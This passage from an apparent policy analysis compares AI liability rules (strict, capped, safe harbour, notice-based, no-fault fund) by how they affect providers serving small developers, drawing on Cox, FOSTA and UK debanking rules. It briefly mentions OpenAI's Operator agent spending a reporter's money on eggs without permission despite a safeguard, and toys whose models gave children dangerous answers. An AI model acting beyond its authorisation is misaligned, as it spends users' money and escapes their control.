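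Most of this trade probably has little to do with liability, because its customers want lower prices or live in countries where providers don't sell. But it does show that refusing people service can leave a provider knowing less about who uses its models, much as remittance firms became harder to monitor when they turned to couriers.

The fraud also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get access. Anthropic has tightened verification for start-up programmes, educational accounts and security researchers, because resellers exploited those routes most often. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic also announced checks of government identity documents and live selfies for some new accounts. Even without any change in liability law, these measures can delay a small developer by a few minutes or lead to a rejected application.

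### Where a dropped developer goes

A developer that loses one AI provider can usually switch to another faster than a bank can find a new correspondent bank. FoloToy's bear was back on sale within two weeks of its suspension, but OpenAI had acted alone. If a law made every American provider pay for accidents involving toys that use its models, a toy maker that was too risky for OpenAI would look just as risky to Google. Rival providers therefore protect small developers from one company's mistakes or whims, but much less from a liability rule that covers the whole industry.

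A small developer that is refused access to rented models can still use an open-weight model. The best of these are some months behind the best rented models. That gap hardly matters to the maker of a talking toy rabbit, since a model from last year can chat well with a six-year-old. It matters more to a three-person firm that looks for security holes, which may lose business to rivals with a newer model.

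Rented models may be helping to close the gap. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies that release open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It says they obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also argues that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But it competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them, and it gives no measure in its post of any harm the copied models caused.

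Few open models come with rules that their makers could enforce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and 61 percent had permissive licences, which generally allow few such limits. Even where a policy might bind a developer, the model's maker often has no practical way to see how the developer uses the model.

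A small firm may not escape monitoring completely, however, because running its own model around the clock is expensive. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, renting one chip would cost about $13,000 a year, more than four times what the rabbit's makers pay now. Unless a small model on an ordinary computer is good enough, they would probably pay a hosting company by the token instead. That company could scan the traffic, but whether it does depends on its policies and on whether the law gives it a reason to.

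The effect on children depends on how many toy makers stop selling and how many continue with less supervision. Suppose a toy has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of seriously injuring a child on a monitored model and a 1 in 500 chance on an unmonitored one. If a provider drops 100 such toy makers and more than 50 of them move to unmonitored models, the expected number of injuries rises, even if all the others close. Nobody knows the true figures, and when someone misuses a model on their own computer, no provider has a log of it.

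### Internet providers and pirated music

Internet providers have also faced claims over their customers' conduct. American record companies spent years trying to make them pay for subscribers who shared music illegally, but the providers reacted very differently from banks.

Under a 1998 copyright law, an internet provider has a safe harbour from such claims if, among other things, it adopts and reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers, had such a policy. In roughly two years it received 163,148 infringement notices from the record companies' tracking firm but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*. The record companies complained that users got 14 chances and that Cox then began reactivating accounts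 immediately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

Sony and other companies sued Cox Communications in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion the following year. The award put strong pressure on Cox to disconnect customers. Cox's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2025) argued that the lower courts had in effect required the company to terminate any account after two notices, a rule that would have covered 57,000 homes and businesses. The verdict comes to about $17,500 for each of them, or about 24 years of revenue from a subscriber paying an assumed $60 a month.

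Some of those accounts belonged to hospitals, dormitories and smaller internet companies. An industry coalition told the Supreme Court that one IP address can serve a whole school or hundreds of a cloud company's customers, in a brief covered by Broadband Breakfast's *SCOTUS Told Fourth Circuit Ruling Could Cut Off Families From Internet*. A rule that counts complaints per account is therefore hardest on customers who serve many other people. An AI reseller with 1,000 honest clients and three bad ones would have the same problem.

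Seven large internet companies, led by Altice USA (2025), warned of mass terminations if the ruling stood. They noted that record companies were seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon and had sought more than $400 million from Frontier. The internet companies wanted the Court to free them from liability, so their forecast deserves some suspicion.

Internet providers' actual measures were much milder. Cox says it suspended more than 67,000 accounts during the period covered by the lawsuit. Suspension warns customers by interrupting their service, and most of those subscribers presumably came back. Grande, a Texas internet provider, was tracking more than 9,000 customers with excessive violations by late 2016. Federal magistrate judge Andrew Austin (2018), in *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Grande Communications Networks LLC et al*, found that Grande had cut off none of its infringing customers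 between October 2010 and May 2017. After record companies sued, it cut off 12.

A likely reason is that subscribers are profitable. Once the cable is in the ground, an internet provider keeps most of what each additional household pays, and it doesn't need to investigate the household first. Internet providers could also fight claims in court, as Cox did for almost eight years. Fighting a supervisor for that long is riskier for a bank, because it needs the same supervisor's permission to open a branch. AI providers facing civil claims could fight as Cox did, which makes them less likely to drop small customers suddenly.

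Cox eventually won in March 2026, when all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the verdict (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The Court held that a company is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that particular subscribers pirate music isn't enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that internet providers now had little reason to keep complying with the safe harbour. If providers suspend and terminate fewer accounts in the next few years, the size of the drop will be useful evidence of how much the threat of liability had influenced them.

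The Cox ruling makes it harder for copyright owners to sue AI companies over what users do with their models. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can also imagine lawyers citing it in disputes about AI systems that go wrong. It would help the rabbit's provider much less, because the provider's own model wrote the sentence about strawberry, whereas Cox carried other people's songs. Earlier in the case, an appeals court cleared Cox of profiting directly from piracy because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI provider that charges by the token, since it earns money from each harmful request.

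### Craigslist closes its personals

Websites reacted much faster to FOSTA, a 2018 American law against online sex trafficking. Until then, federal law had shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. FOSTA removed part of that protection and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, took down its American personals section on 23 March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before the president signed it. Advertisements for paid sex had dominated the section, according to Zeng, Smith and Danaher's *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, but people looking for a date lost it too. This is the clearest case so far of a company dropping a whole class of users because of liability. It responded to a change in the law and affected people who had broken no rule.

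The formula explains why Craigslist readily closed its personals section while Cox held on to its subscribers. Personal ads on Craigslist were free, so the section brought in little or no revenue to offset the risk of prosecution and lawsuits. Small developers as a group look more like Cox's subscribers, because together they bring in a lot of money. But makers of children's toys look more like the personals section, because a provider could ban their products, lose very little revenue and avoid the risk of a toy saying something harmful to a child.

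Lane and Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, argue that many platforms went further than FOSTA required because overcomplying was easier than judging each case. They wrote for Fight for the Future, which campaigns against such laws, but the record of prosecutions gives them some support. By June 2021, federal prosecutors had used the new law only once, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Craigslist couldn't have known that in advance, and the people who run a website can hardly dismiss a possible prison sentence because it is unlikely.

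The online commercial sex market continued, but many platforms moved overseas, and buyers and sellers scattered among the sites that remained. This made it harder for investigators to collect tips and evidence. FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions* notes that GAO couldn't say how much of this FOSTA caused, because federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, in the same month that FOSTA became law. The change was probably dangerous for the people who had advertised on these sites. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that sex workers who lost the websites had to find clients on the street.

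## Which liability rules keep small customers served

Legislators can decide how much of the harm from a customer's product the provider must pay for, which affects which small customers are worth keeping. In the earlier figures, the estate agents' firm and the maker of the talking rabbit each bring the provider a margin of $1,500 a year, before $200 for an automated check. The estate agents' firm causes an expected $50 of harm a year, and the toy maker causes $5,000.

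Somebody bears that $5,000 under every rule. The toy maker has $40,000 and can cover almost none of it. The rest falls on the provider, on the families of injured children, or on other customers through higher prices. If a rule keeps the toy maker served but doesn't make the rabbit safer, it only moves the loss away from the provider.

### Full, partial and fault-based liability

Under strict joint and several liability, the provider earns $1,250 a year from the estate agents' firm and loses $3,700 on the toy maker. Injured families could in theory collect their full damages from the provider, but the provider would probably drop the toy maker or add a surcharge before any accident happened. If the toy maker then sold toy rabbits that ran on an open model, an injured girl's parents could collect only the toy maker's $40,000.

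Full liability rewards better safeguards. Suppose a special filter for children's products would halve the rabbit's accidents and cost $800 a year for each toy maker. It would save the provider $2,500 a year in liability, so the provider would want it for any toy maker it had to serve. But the provider would still lose $2,000 a year on the firm, and it could avoid that loss by refusing to serve it. At $800 a year, the filter would have to prevent more than 90 percent of accidents to make the toy maker a profitable customer. A provider that developed such a filter could profit from customers its rivals turned away.

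Now suppose each company pays only its own share of the damages, and juries usually assign the provider 20 percent. The provider earns $1,290 from the estate agents' firm and $300 from the toy maker, so it keeps both as customers. After a $5 million accident, the provider pays $1 million, the toy maker pays its $40,000, and the family never receives the remaining $3.96 million. The filter now costs more than the $500 it saves the provider.

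The toy maker could lose access under this rule too. Serving it becomes unprofitable if the provider's share passes 26 percent, and a jury sets that share after the accident. In the earlier lawsuit over the heart tablets, the provider's share was 30 percent, which would turn the $300 profit from serving the toy maker into a $200 loss.

Negligence could work better for both firms if providers knew what counted as reasonable care. If courts expected an automated check of every customer and the special filter for children's products, a provider that used both would owe nothing after an accident. It would earn $1,300 from the estate agents' firm and $500 from the toy maker, so it would buy the filter and keep serving the toy maker. Families would bear the remaining $2,500 of expected harm.

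In reality, providers have to guess whether they will be found careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the lack of clear development and deployment standards as a major barrier to judging fault. If the provider expected juries to find it careless in more than one in five accidents, even with the filter, it would drop the toy maker.

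Haykel suggests that legislatures could presume a developer liable when its agent departs from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had kept reasonable safeguards. This would help families, who can't inspect the model, and providers would know roughly what they need to do. The presumption can't work well until somebody publishes good practices, which is one reason Haykel also wants developers to disclose more about their safety methods.

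Fault-based rules can also leave injured adults with nothing because they were partly at fault themselves. Haykel notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who was even 1 percent at fault for the injury recovers nothing in an ordinary negligence case. A tenant who followed an app's bad advice about an eviction notice without reading the notice might therefore lose, however careless the provider had been.

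### A ceiling on damages

For a $5 million accident, a cap of $1 million per incident and a 20 percent share give the provider the same results, $1,290 from the estate agents' firm and $300 from the toy maker. The two rules differ for accidents of other sizes. For a $500,000 injury, the provider pays the full amount under the cap but only $100,000 under the 20 percent share. For a $50 million injury, it pays $1 million under the cap and $10 million under the share.

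A cap therefore works fairly well for people with moderate injuries and badly for those with the worst ones. It also gives the provider no reason to spend money on reducing the damage from a very serious accident if that damage would still exceed $1 million. The provider still has a reason to make accidents rarer, but it is only a fifth as strong as under full liability for $5 million.

Haykel proposes a liability cap as a reward for developers that pass an independent audit. The argument for a cap is that a provider would know its maximum exposure but still have something to lose. That certainty would help small customers, because a provider can price a known maximum more easily than an open-ended risk. But with these numbers, any cap above $1.3 million leaves the toy maker unprofitable to serve, so a $2 million cap would reduce what badly injured children receive without keeping the toy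 maker served.

How "incident" is defined could matter as much. If one flaw in a model injured 1,000 children through different toys in the same week, the provider would argue that it owed $1 million for a single incident, while the families would argue that it owed up to $1 billion for 1,000 incidents.

### Safe harbours and their checklists

If a provider can earn a safe harbour with the $200 automated check, it makes $1,300 from each firm and keeps both customers. The family of a girl hurt by the rabbit gets $40,000. Since the provider owes nothing after passing the check, it gains nothing from the $800 filter and won't buy it. If the legislature adds the filter to the checklist, the provider will buy it and still make $500 from the toy maker, but it won't buy the next improvement until somebody updates the list.

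Suppose the checklist instead requires the provider to compile a file on each customer by hand, which costs $2,000 per customer. The provider then loses $500 on each customer, including the harmless one. Banks reviewed their small foreign clients under similar rules.

The harm to the estate agents' firm depends on whether the provider is allowed to skip the file. If it is, the provider will accept the $50 of expected liability and keep earning $1,250. It would drop only the toy maker, on which it loses money with or without a file. A costly safe harbour puts harmless firms at risk of being dropped when the file is compulsory, or when one missing file removes the provider's protection for all customers.

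Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued for such bargains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2025. He thinks that courts may well extend ordinary tort law to AI even if no legislature acts, and that the cost could stop the industry's growth. Under one of his compromises, developers would accept a public or private regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on damages. Under another, an industry or standards body would publish best practices. Companies that followed them would be effectively immune, and those that chose not to could rely on their own methods and insurance. That option would help small customers because providers could skip checks that cost more than the risks they address.

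Ball supports his case with technologies that developed under some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. These examples show that innovation can happen under such protection, but they are little evidence that the protection was necessary, since cars and medicines developed under product liability.

Haykel doubts that anyone can write a good enough checklist yet. Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, had a safeguard against making purchases without permission, but it still spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs. AI also changes so fast that an audit could be out of date within weeks or months. SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against injury claims. Haykel warned that such bodies might compete for developers' fees by being lenient. The bill would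 have let the state's attorney general revoke a lenient body's charter, but it is unclear whether the attorney general's staff would know enough to spot outdated methods.

Ball also sketched an arrangement in which AI systems acting for the provider and the customer would negotiate a contract dividing the risk of each use, without a common checklist. In return, the provider would get immunity from tort claims. The provider might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. The toy maker might get a quote for the $3,700 surcharge instead of a refusal.

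In a reply to Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional, a reader objected that the difficult cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. The girl who swallowed the tablets, for example, had no such contract. Ball had partly anticipated this by suggesting that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that legislators could set minimum terms. Most of the protection for third parties would have to come from those minimum terms, because a toy firm with $40,000 and a provider with immunity both have little reason to pay to protect a stranger.

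Haykel describes a different limit, under which the provider is immune only from claims by users and businesses that chose to deploy the AI. This is fairer to bystanders than full immunity because they could still sue, but it would hardly make the provider more willing to serve the toy maker, since the expensive claims come from families rather than the toy firm. A court would also have to decide whether a six-year-old who talks to a toy rabbit is a user who accepted the risk.

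A safe harbour leaves fewer victims uncompensated when someone who can pay remains liable. Under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, developers would be immune from certain claims over tools that licensed professionals use, provided they published a model card and key design specifications. The bill wouldn't cover the toy firm's rabbit. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), doctors and lawyers would stay responsible for the advice they gave, and most of them have insurance or more money than the toy firm. The bill could therefore make it safer for a provider to serve a small company that sells research software to law firms, with little added risk that the law firms' clients would go uncompensated.

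### OpenAI and the Illinois bill

The best-known attempt to limit AI developers' liability in 2026 concerned much larger disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), bill SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a leading model caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to result either from somebody creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

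The bill covered both cases where a customer used a rented model to build a weapon and cases where a model acted alone. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

To qualify for the immunity, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It also could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for such models or by giving a federal agency access for testing.

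The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and, if it ran the model itself, how it would monitor use. But the bill set no minimum standard for either, and it tied the immunity to following the protocol before release. A provider that stopped monitoring its API customers after release could still argue that it had met the conditions, unless a court found it reckless.

The bill would have changed nothing for the rabbit, because one injured child is far below the threshold. The estate agents' firm might have benefited. In the earlier figures, a 1 in 10 million chance that a criminal would use the firm's account to cause a $10 billion loss reduced the provider's expected profit from $1,250 to $250. If all states had adopted the bill, the provider could have ignored most of that risk and would have had less reason to distrust small accounts it knew little about. The victims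 would have borne the loss, because neither the criminal nor the small firm could pay $10 billion.

OpenAI's stated reason for backing the bill was similar to this argument about access. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

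Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill required very little of developers and gave them nearly total protection. Anat Lior added that the law usually holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, whereas victims under this bill would have had to prove intent or recklessness. Their criticism is persuasive, because a developer could have gained immunity for a disaster that killed hundreds by publishing two documents and following its own plan, even if the plan was poor.

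In May 2026 OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the safe harbour and had merely been silent about it, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, because the immunity was the bill's main effect. A developer that published nothing would have lost the immunity but faced no other penalty. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

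The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to write and follow safety frameworks and have third parties audit their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

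An audit of this kind costs the provider about the same whether it has 1,000 customers or a million, so dropping a small firm saves little. If the provider needed a $2,000 file on each small firm, dropping one would save that amount. The audits may lead providers to improve their safeguards against disasters, but they provide no compensation for people who are hurt.

### Liability after a complaint

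A legislature could make a provider liable only if it was notified of a dangerous product and failed to act. American copyright law treats websites that host users' uploads roughly this way. With the same $200 check, the provider would earn $1,300 from each firm until somebody complained.

The first family harmed would bear the loss that alerted the provider to the danger. OpenAI suspended the maker of the talking bear within a day of a consumer group publishing its findings, which would presumably have satisfied such a rule. A child hurt by the bear a week earlier would have had no claim against OpenAI, though later children would have been better protected.

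Complaints can also be false, so a rival could use one to get a harmless competitor cut off. Suppose a rival emails the provider to say that the estate agents' firm is secretly selling something as dangerous as the rabbit. Investigating by hand costs $2,000, more than the provider earns from the firm in a year. If the provider thinks the complaint is 30 percent likely to be true, ignoring it means about $1,500 of expected liability. The cheapest response is then to drop the firm without investigating, unless the provider expects to keep it as a customer for at least two years.

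Supporters of a notice rule can cite the internet provider Cox, which terminated very few subscribers despite receiving a large number of piracy notices. Notices don't force a company to remove customers if it can safely ignore most notices. But Cox did this before the $1 billion verdict, and it later warned that stricter enforcement would mean mass disconnections.

The harm a false complaint does to a firm therefore depends largely on what counts as acting on it. If a provider could satisfy the law by forwarding the complaint, limiting the product and giving the firm a week to fix its system prompt, a false complaint would inconvenience the firm without seriously harming it. The law would also have to specify whether the provider's own logs count as notice. If they do, a provider takes on more liability by scanning more conversations, but if they don't, it may prefer not to scan them and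 could also make its complaint form hard to find.

### Strict liability for disasters only

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses nearly the same thresholds as the Illinois bill but reaches the opposite result. A leading developer would owe compensation for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. The paper argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also argues that those companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, so the law should give them a strong reason to make models safe before release.

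Under this rule, the provider would pay nothing for a single poisoning, so with no other liability it would earn $1,300 from each firm. If each firm also carried the 1 in 10 million chance of a $10 billion loss, that profit would fall to $300. The provider would still serve both firms, but it would drop them if it estimated that chance to be slightly higher. In practice, other laws would still apply to ordinary accidents, because the Future of Life Institute would leave existing negligence and product claims in place.

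Ball objects to relying on this kind of rule. He thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent the most extreme harms, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such costs. If he is right, the threat of catastrophic liability will neither make models much safer nor make providers drop many small customers. Liability could still compensate victims up to what the provider and its insurers can pay, though a large enough disaster would leave the provider itself judgment-proof.

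The proposal would also affect the open models that dropped customers might turn to. For five years, a developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of the model or of models derived from it. This would reduce the advantage of moving a dangerous product to an open model, at least when a court could reach the model's developer. Collecting from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could be difficult. An American company might respond by releasing fewer open models, which would leave small firms with fewer alternatives.

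### Strict liability for the model's own faults

Another way to narrow strict liability is to apply it only to defects in the model. Suppose one in five of the rabbit's accidents would have happened even with a careful system prompt, and the toy maker's reckless instructions cause the rest. The provider's expected liability is then $1,000, so it earns $300 from the toy maker, the same as if it were liable for 20 percent of every accident. But one in five families now collects the full $5 million, and the others get only what the toy maker has.

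The provider would keep a full incentive to fix the model, which is the part it controls best. It would have no such incentive to look for reckless system prompts, because it would not be liable for the harm they caused.

Courts would have to sort the accidents into these two groups, and the proposals divide them differently. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill treats prompts as ordinary use, so a provider might pay for many accidents that the toy firm's instructions helped cause. Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would make a deployer liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" to the product, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to an express warranty. The provider would argue that the toy firm's instruction never to leave a child's question unanswered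 was a substantial change, and the parents would argue that it was a setting the provider had offered to every customer.

"Strict" liability can also be less strict than its name suggests. Ball notes that since 1998, the test for design defects in influential guidance for American judges has been to weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Under such a rule, a provider with a sensible design might owe less than $1,000 a year for the rabbit, and the families would bear more of the losses.

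### Paying victims from a fund

Every rule discussed so far that keeps the toy maker served at its present price leaves some badly injured people with little or nothing. A no-fault fund could pay them without making the provider drop any customers. Companies pay a levy into the fund, and victims claim from it without proving that anyone was careless. An American programme for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion this way since the 1980s, Haykel reports.

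Suppose a provider has 99 customers like the estate agents' firm and one toy maker. Together they cause about $9,950 of expected harm a year, or roughly $100 per firm. If the provider pays a flat $100 levy per customer and owes nothing else, it earns $1,200 from each. Families receive full compensation, and all 100 firms keep their access.

The fund deters harm poorly because charges on 99 harmless firms' accounts help pay for the harm the rabbit causes. Neither the provider nor the toy maker saves anything by making the rabbit safer. The fund could charge $5,000 for the toy maker and $50 for each of the others, but the provider would then lose $3,700 on the toy maker again.

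Haykel also points out that the levy could be far too low or too high, because nobody yet has good data on how often AI agents cause harm, and that if membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the others. One response is to start with a narrow field, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents, and to require companies to report incidents. Another is to copy the American oil spill fund, which pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't and then tries to recover the money. Recovery would restore some deterrence, but the fund could recover almost nothing from the toy firm. If it pursued the provider for the full amount, the provider would once again have a reason to drop the firm.

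### The rules side by side

The dollar figures show what the provider earns in a year from the estate agents' firm and the toy maker, in that order.

| Rule | Small customers served? | Risky uses deterred? | Victims paid? | Safeguards improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict joint and several liability | Only the harmless firm (+$1,250, −$3,700) | Strongly | In full, if the provider still serves the firm | Strong incentive |
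| Several liability, 20% share | Both (+$1,290, +$300) | Weakly | About a fifth of the loss | Weak incentive |
| Negligence with a known standard | Both (+$1,300, +$500) | As far as the standard requires | Only if the provider was careless | Up to the standard |
| Cap of $1 million per incident | Both (+$1,290, +$300) | Weakly | Up to about $1 million | Weak, and weakest for the worst harms |
| Safe harbour for a $200 automated check | Both (+$1,300, +$1,300) | Only what the check catches | Almost nothing | Nothing beyond the checklist |
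| Safe harbour with a compulsory $2,000 file | Neither (−$500, −$500) | Yes, but harmless uses too | Almost nothing | Mostly better paperwork |
| Liability after notice | Both, until a complaint (+$1,300, +$1,300) | After the first complaint | Not the first victims | Faster responses, but less reason to look |
| Strict liability for catastrophes only | Both (+$1,300 each, or +$300 with the catastrophic risk) | Only catastrophic uses | Only after a catastrophe, as far as the provider can pay | For extreme risks, if managers take them seriously |
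| Strict liability for model defects only | Both (+$1,290, +$300) | Weakly | In full for defects, otherwise almost nothing | Strong for the model, none for checking customers |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Both (+$1,200, +$1,200) | Hardly | In full, if the levy is high enough | Little incentive |

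## Rules on notice, appeal, insurance and shared checks

Legislators can also help small customers without changing how much the provider pays after an accident. They can require the provider to give notice before closing an account, or to serve people it would rather refuse. Providers can share customer files to cut the cost of checks, and the toy maker can buy insurance. Governments and banks have tried most of these ideas on bank clients.

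### Ninety days and a reason

In 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage accused Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, of closing his accounts because of his political views. The dispute led to new rules on closing payment accounts, which took effect in April 2026, according to Starling Insights' *ICYMI* (2026).

*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) require a bank to give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, before ending an open-ended contract signed on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the client to understand them. It must also tell the client how to complain, first to the bank and then, if the client is eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an outside body that settles disputes. Online payment processors must follow the same rules (DLA Piper,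 *Terminating payment services*, 2025).

HM Treasury thought two months' notice was too short for some people and businesses to find another bank. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates the cost to banks and payment firms at £76.1 million over ten years. It puts no monetary value on the expected benefits, which are a better experience for clients and a "minor to negligible boost" to economic confidence.

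It is too early to say whether the rules work. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that banks can choose whether to apply the rules to older contracts. Many existing clients may therefore still get only two months' notice. The available figures mostly show why the government acted. Which? reports that account closures rose from 45,091 in 2016–17 to an estimated 408,000 in 2023–24. GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* gives a later count of about 453,000, though the two outlets label the years differently.

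The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, fewer than one for every hundred accounts closed, and upheld 36 percent of such complaints, up from 27 percent or less in earlier years, according to City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* reports that complaints from businesses rose by 81 percent to 666. An upheld complaint doesn't always reopen the account, because the ombudsman can order compensation for bad handling instead.

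Anthropic judges appeals against its own bans, and it reversed the ban in 11 percent of the appeals it received in the first half of 2026. The two rates aren't really comparable, since many of Anthropic's banned users probably did break the rules. But a company has more reason than an outsider to stand by its first decision, so an AI version of the British rules would need someone outside the company to hear the second complaint.

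It would also have to limit who gets a reasoned notice. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. If employees spent five minutes explaining each ban, the work would take 950,000 hours and require more than 1,000 people working full time. A law could reserve the right to a reasoned notice for API customers with at least 30 days of paid use, which would exclude most accounts that scripts open with stolen cards. Software could write the explanations, provided they named the rule and the product, which would give customers more information than Belo received.

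Giving harmless customers notice costs the provider little. It would earn about $360 from the estate agents' firm over a 90-day notice period, after subtracting expected harm. Ninety days is probably longer than most developers need, since many can move to another model within days. The EU's 2019 rules for online marketplaces required 30 days' notice for sellers.

But notice only gives a customer time to find another provider, and the alternatives may be poor. In one of the eight countries that the World Bank studied in 2017, a bank's cost per transaction rose from $9 to between $50 and $60 when it changed correspondent banks. Notice also doesn't help a firm that never got an account. If dropping a customer becomes slow, the provider has more reason to refuse doubtful customers at the start. Google's ban on products for under-18s already excludes the toy maker at that stage.

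The British rules have another gap that would matter for AI. A bank and a business client can agree that the rules don't apply, unless the client is a charity or a micro-enterprise (roughly, a firm with fewer than ten employees). A software company with 30 employees could therefore lose its rights by accepting a contract's terms online, though the two-person toy firm would keep them.

### Removing a dangerous customer quickly

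If a provider must give notice before cutting off a firm's access to a model, a dangerous product can keep running in the meantime. A product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident each year has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing one during a 90-day notice period. The risk is higher if the firm is already known to be reckless, which may be why the provider wants to drop it.

Obeying a notice law could also expose the provider to liability. If a child were hurt during the notice period, her parents could argue that the provider had known of the danger and kept serving the firm. The law would have to specify that obeying it isn't negligent, or let the provider restrict the product at once.

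The British rules make exceptions to the notice requirement. A bank doesn't have to give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is using the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it can't complete the legally required customer checks. The same applies if it reasonably believes that the client is probably committing an offence while supplying goods or services to others and is using the account to do so. If a client harasses staff or lied when opening the account, the bank must give notice and reasons but doesn't have to wait 90 days. DLA Piper notes that concern about the bank's reputation isn't an exception.

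The Treasury first proposed a stricter test for serious crime that required the bank to have a reasonable belief rather than reasonable grounds to suspect. It dropped this test after the industry objected that it was too hard to meet. A provider would probably make the same objection, because its classifiers also produce suspicions more often than proof.

An AI law that copied these exceptions word for word might have protected the talking bear, because a toy that tells children where to find matches is dangerous but its maker may not have committed any crime. The law would need a further exception for a serious risk of injury. A provider could then call almost any product dangerous, so somebody would have to review the provider's decision soon afterwards.

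EU payment law already has such a procedure for firms that read people's bank data or start payments for them with their permission. A bank can block one of these firms immediately, but only for reasons that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access and are backed by evidence. It must report the case at once to the regulator, which assesses it and steps in if necessary. The text of the new Payment Services Regulation that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in April keeps this procedure. The Council adopted the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so not before autumn 2028.

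For AI, a government would have to find an authority that could judge a system prompt within days, because a small firm might run out of money waiting for a slower decision. The law could restore access automatically if the authority missed a ten-day deadline, but a backlog could then put a dangerous toy back on sale.

The provider could also limit the product instead of the account. If it blocked the rabbit's conversations with children but let the firm keep testing, the firm could rewrite its prompt and resubmit it for review. A cap on use is cruder. Cutting the rabbit's traffic by 90 percent would reduce expected harm over 90 days from about $1,230 to $120, but customers would be unhappy with a toy that stopped talking after a few minutes. Fast suspension, quick review and narrow limits together resolve most of the safety objection to notice. They do less to resolve the objection to a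 duty to serve, because that duty may require a provider to keep a risky customer for years.

### A duty to serve

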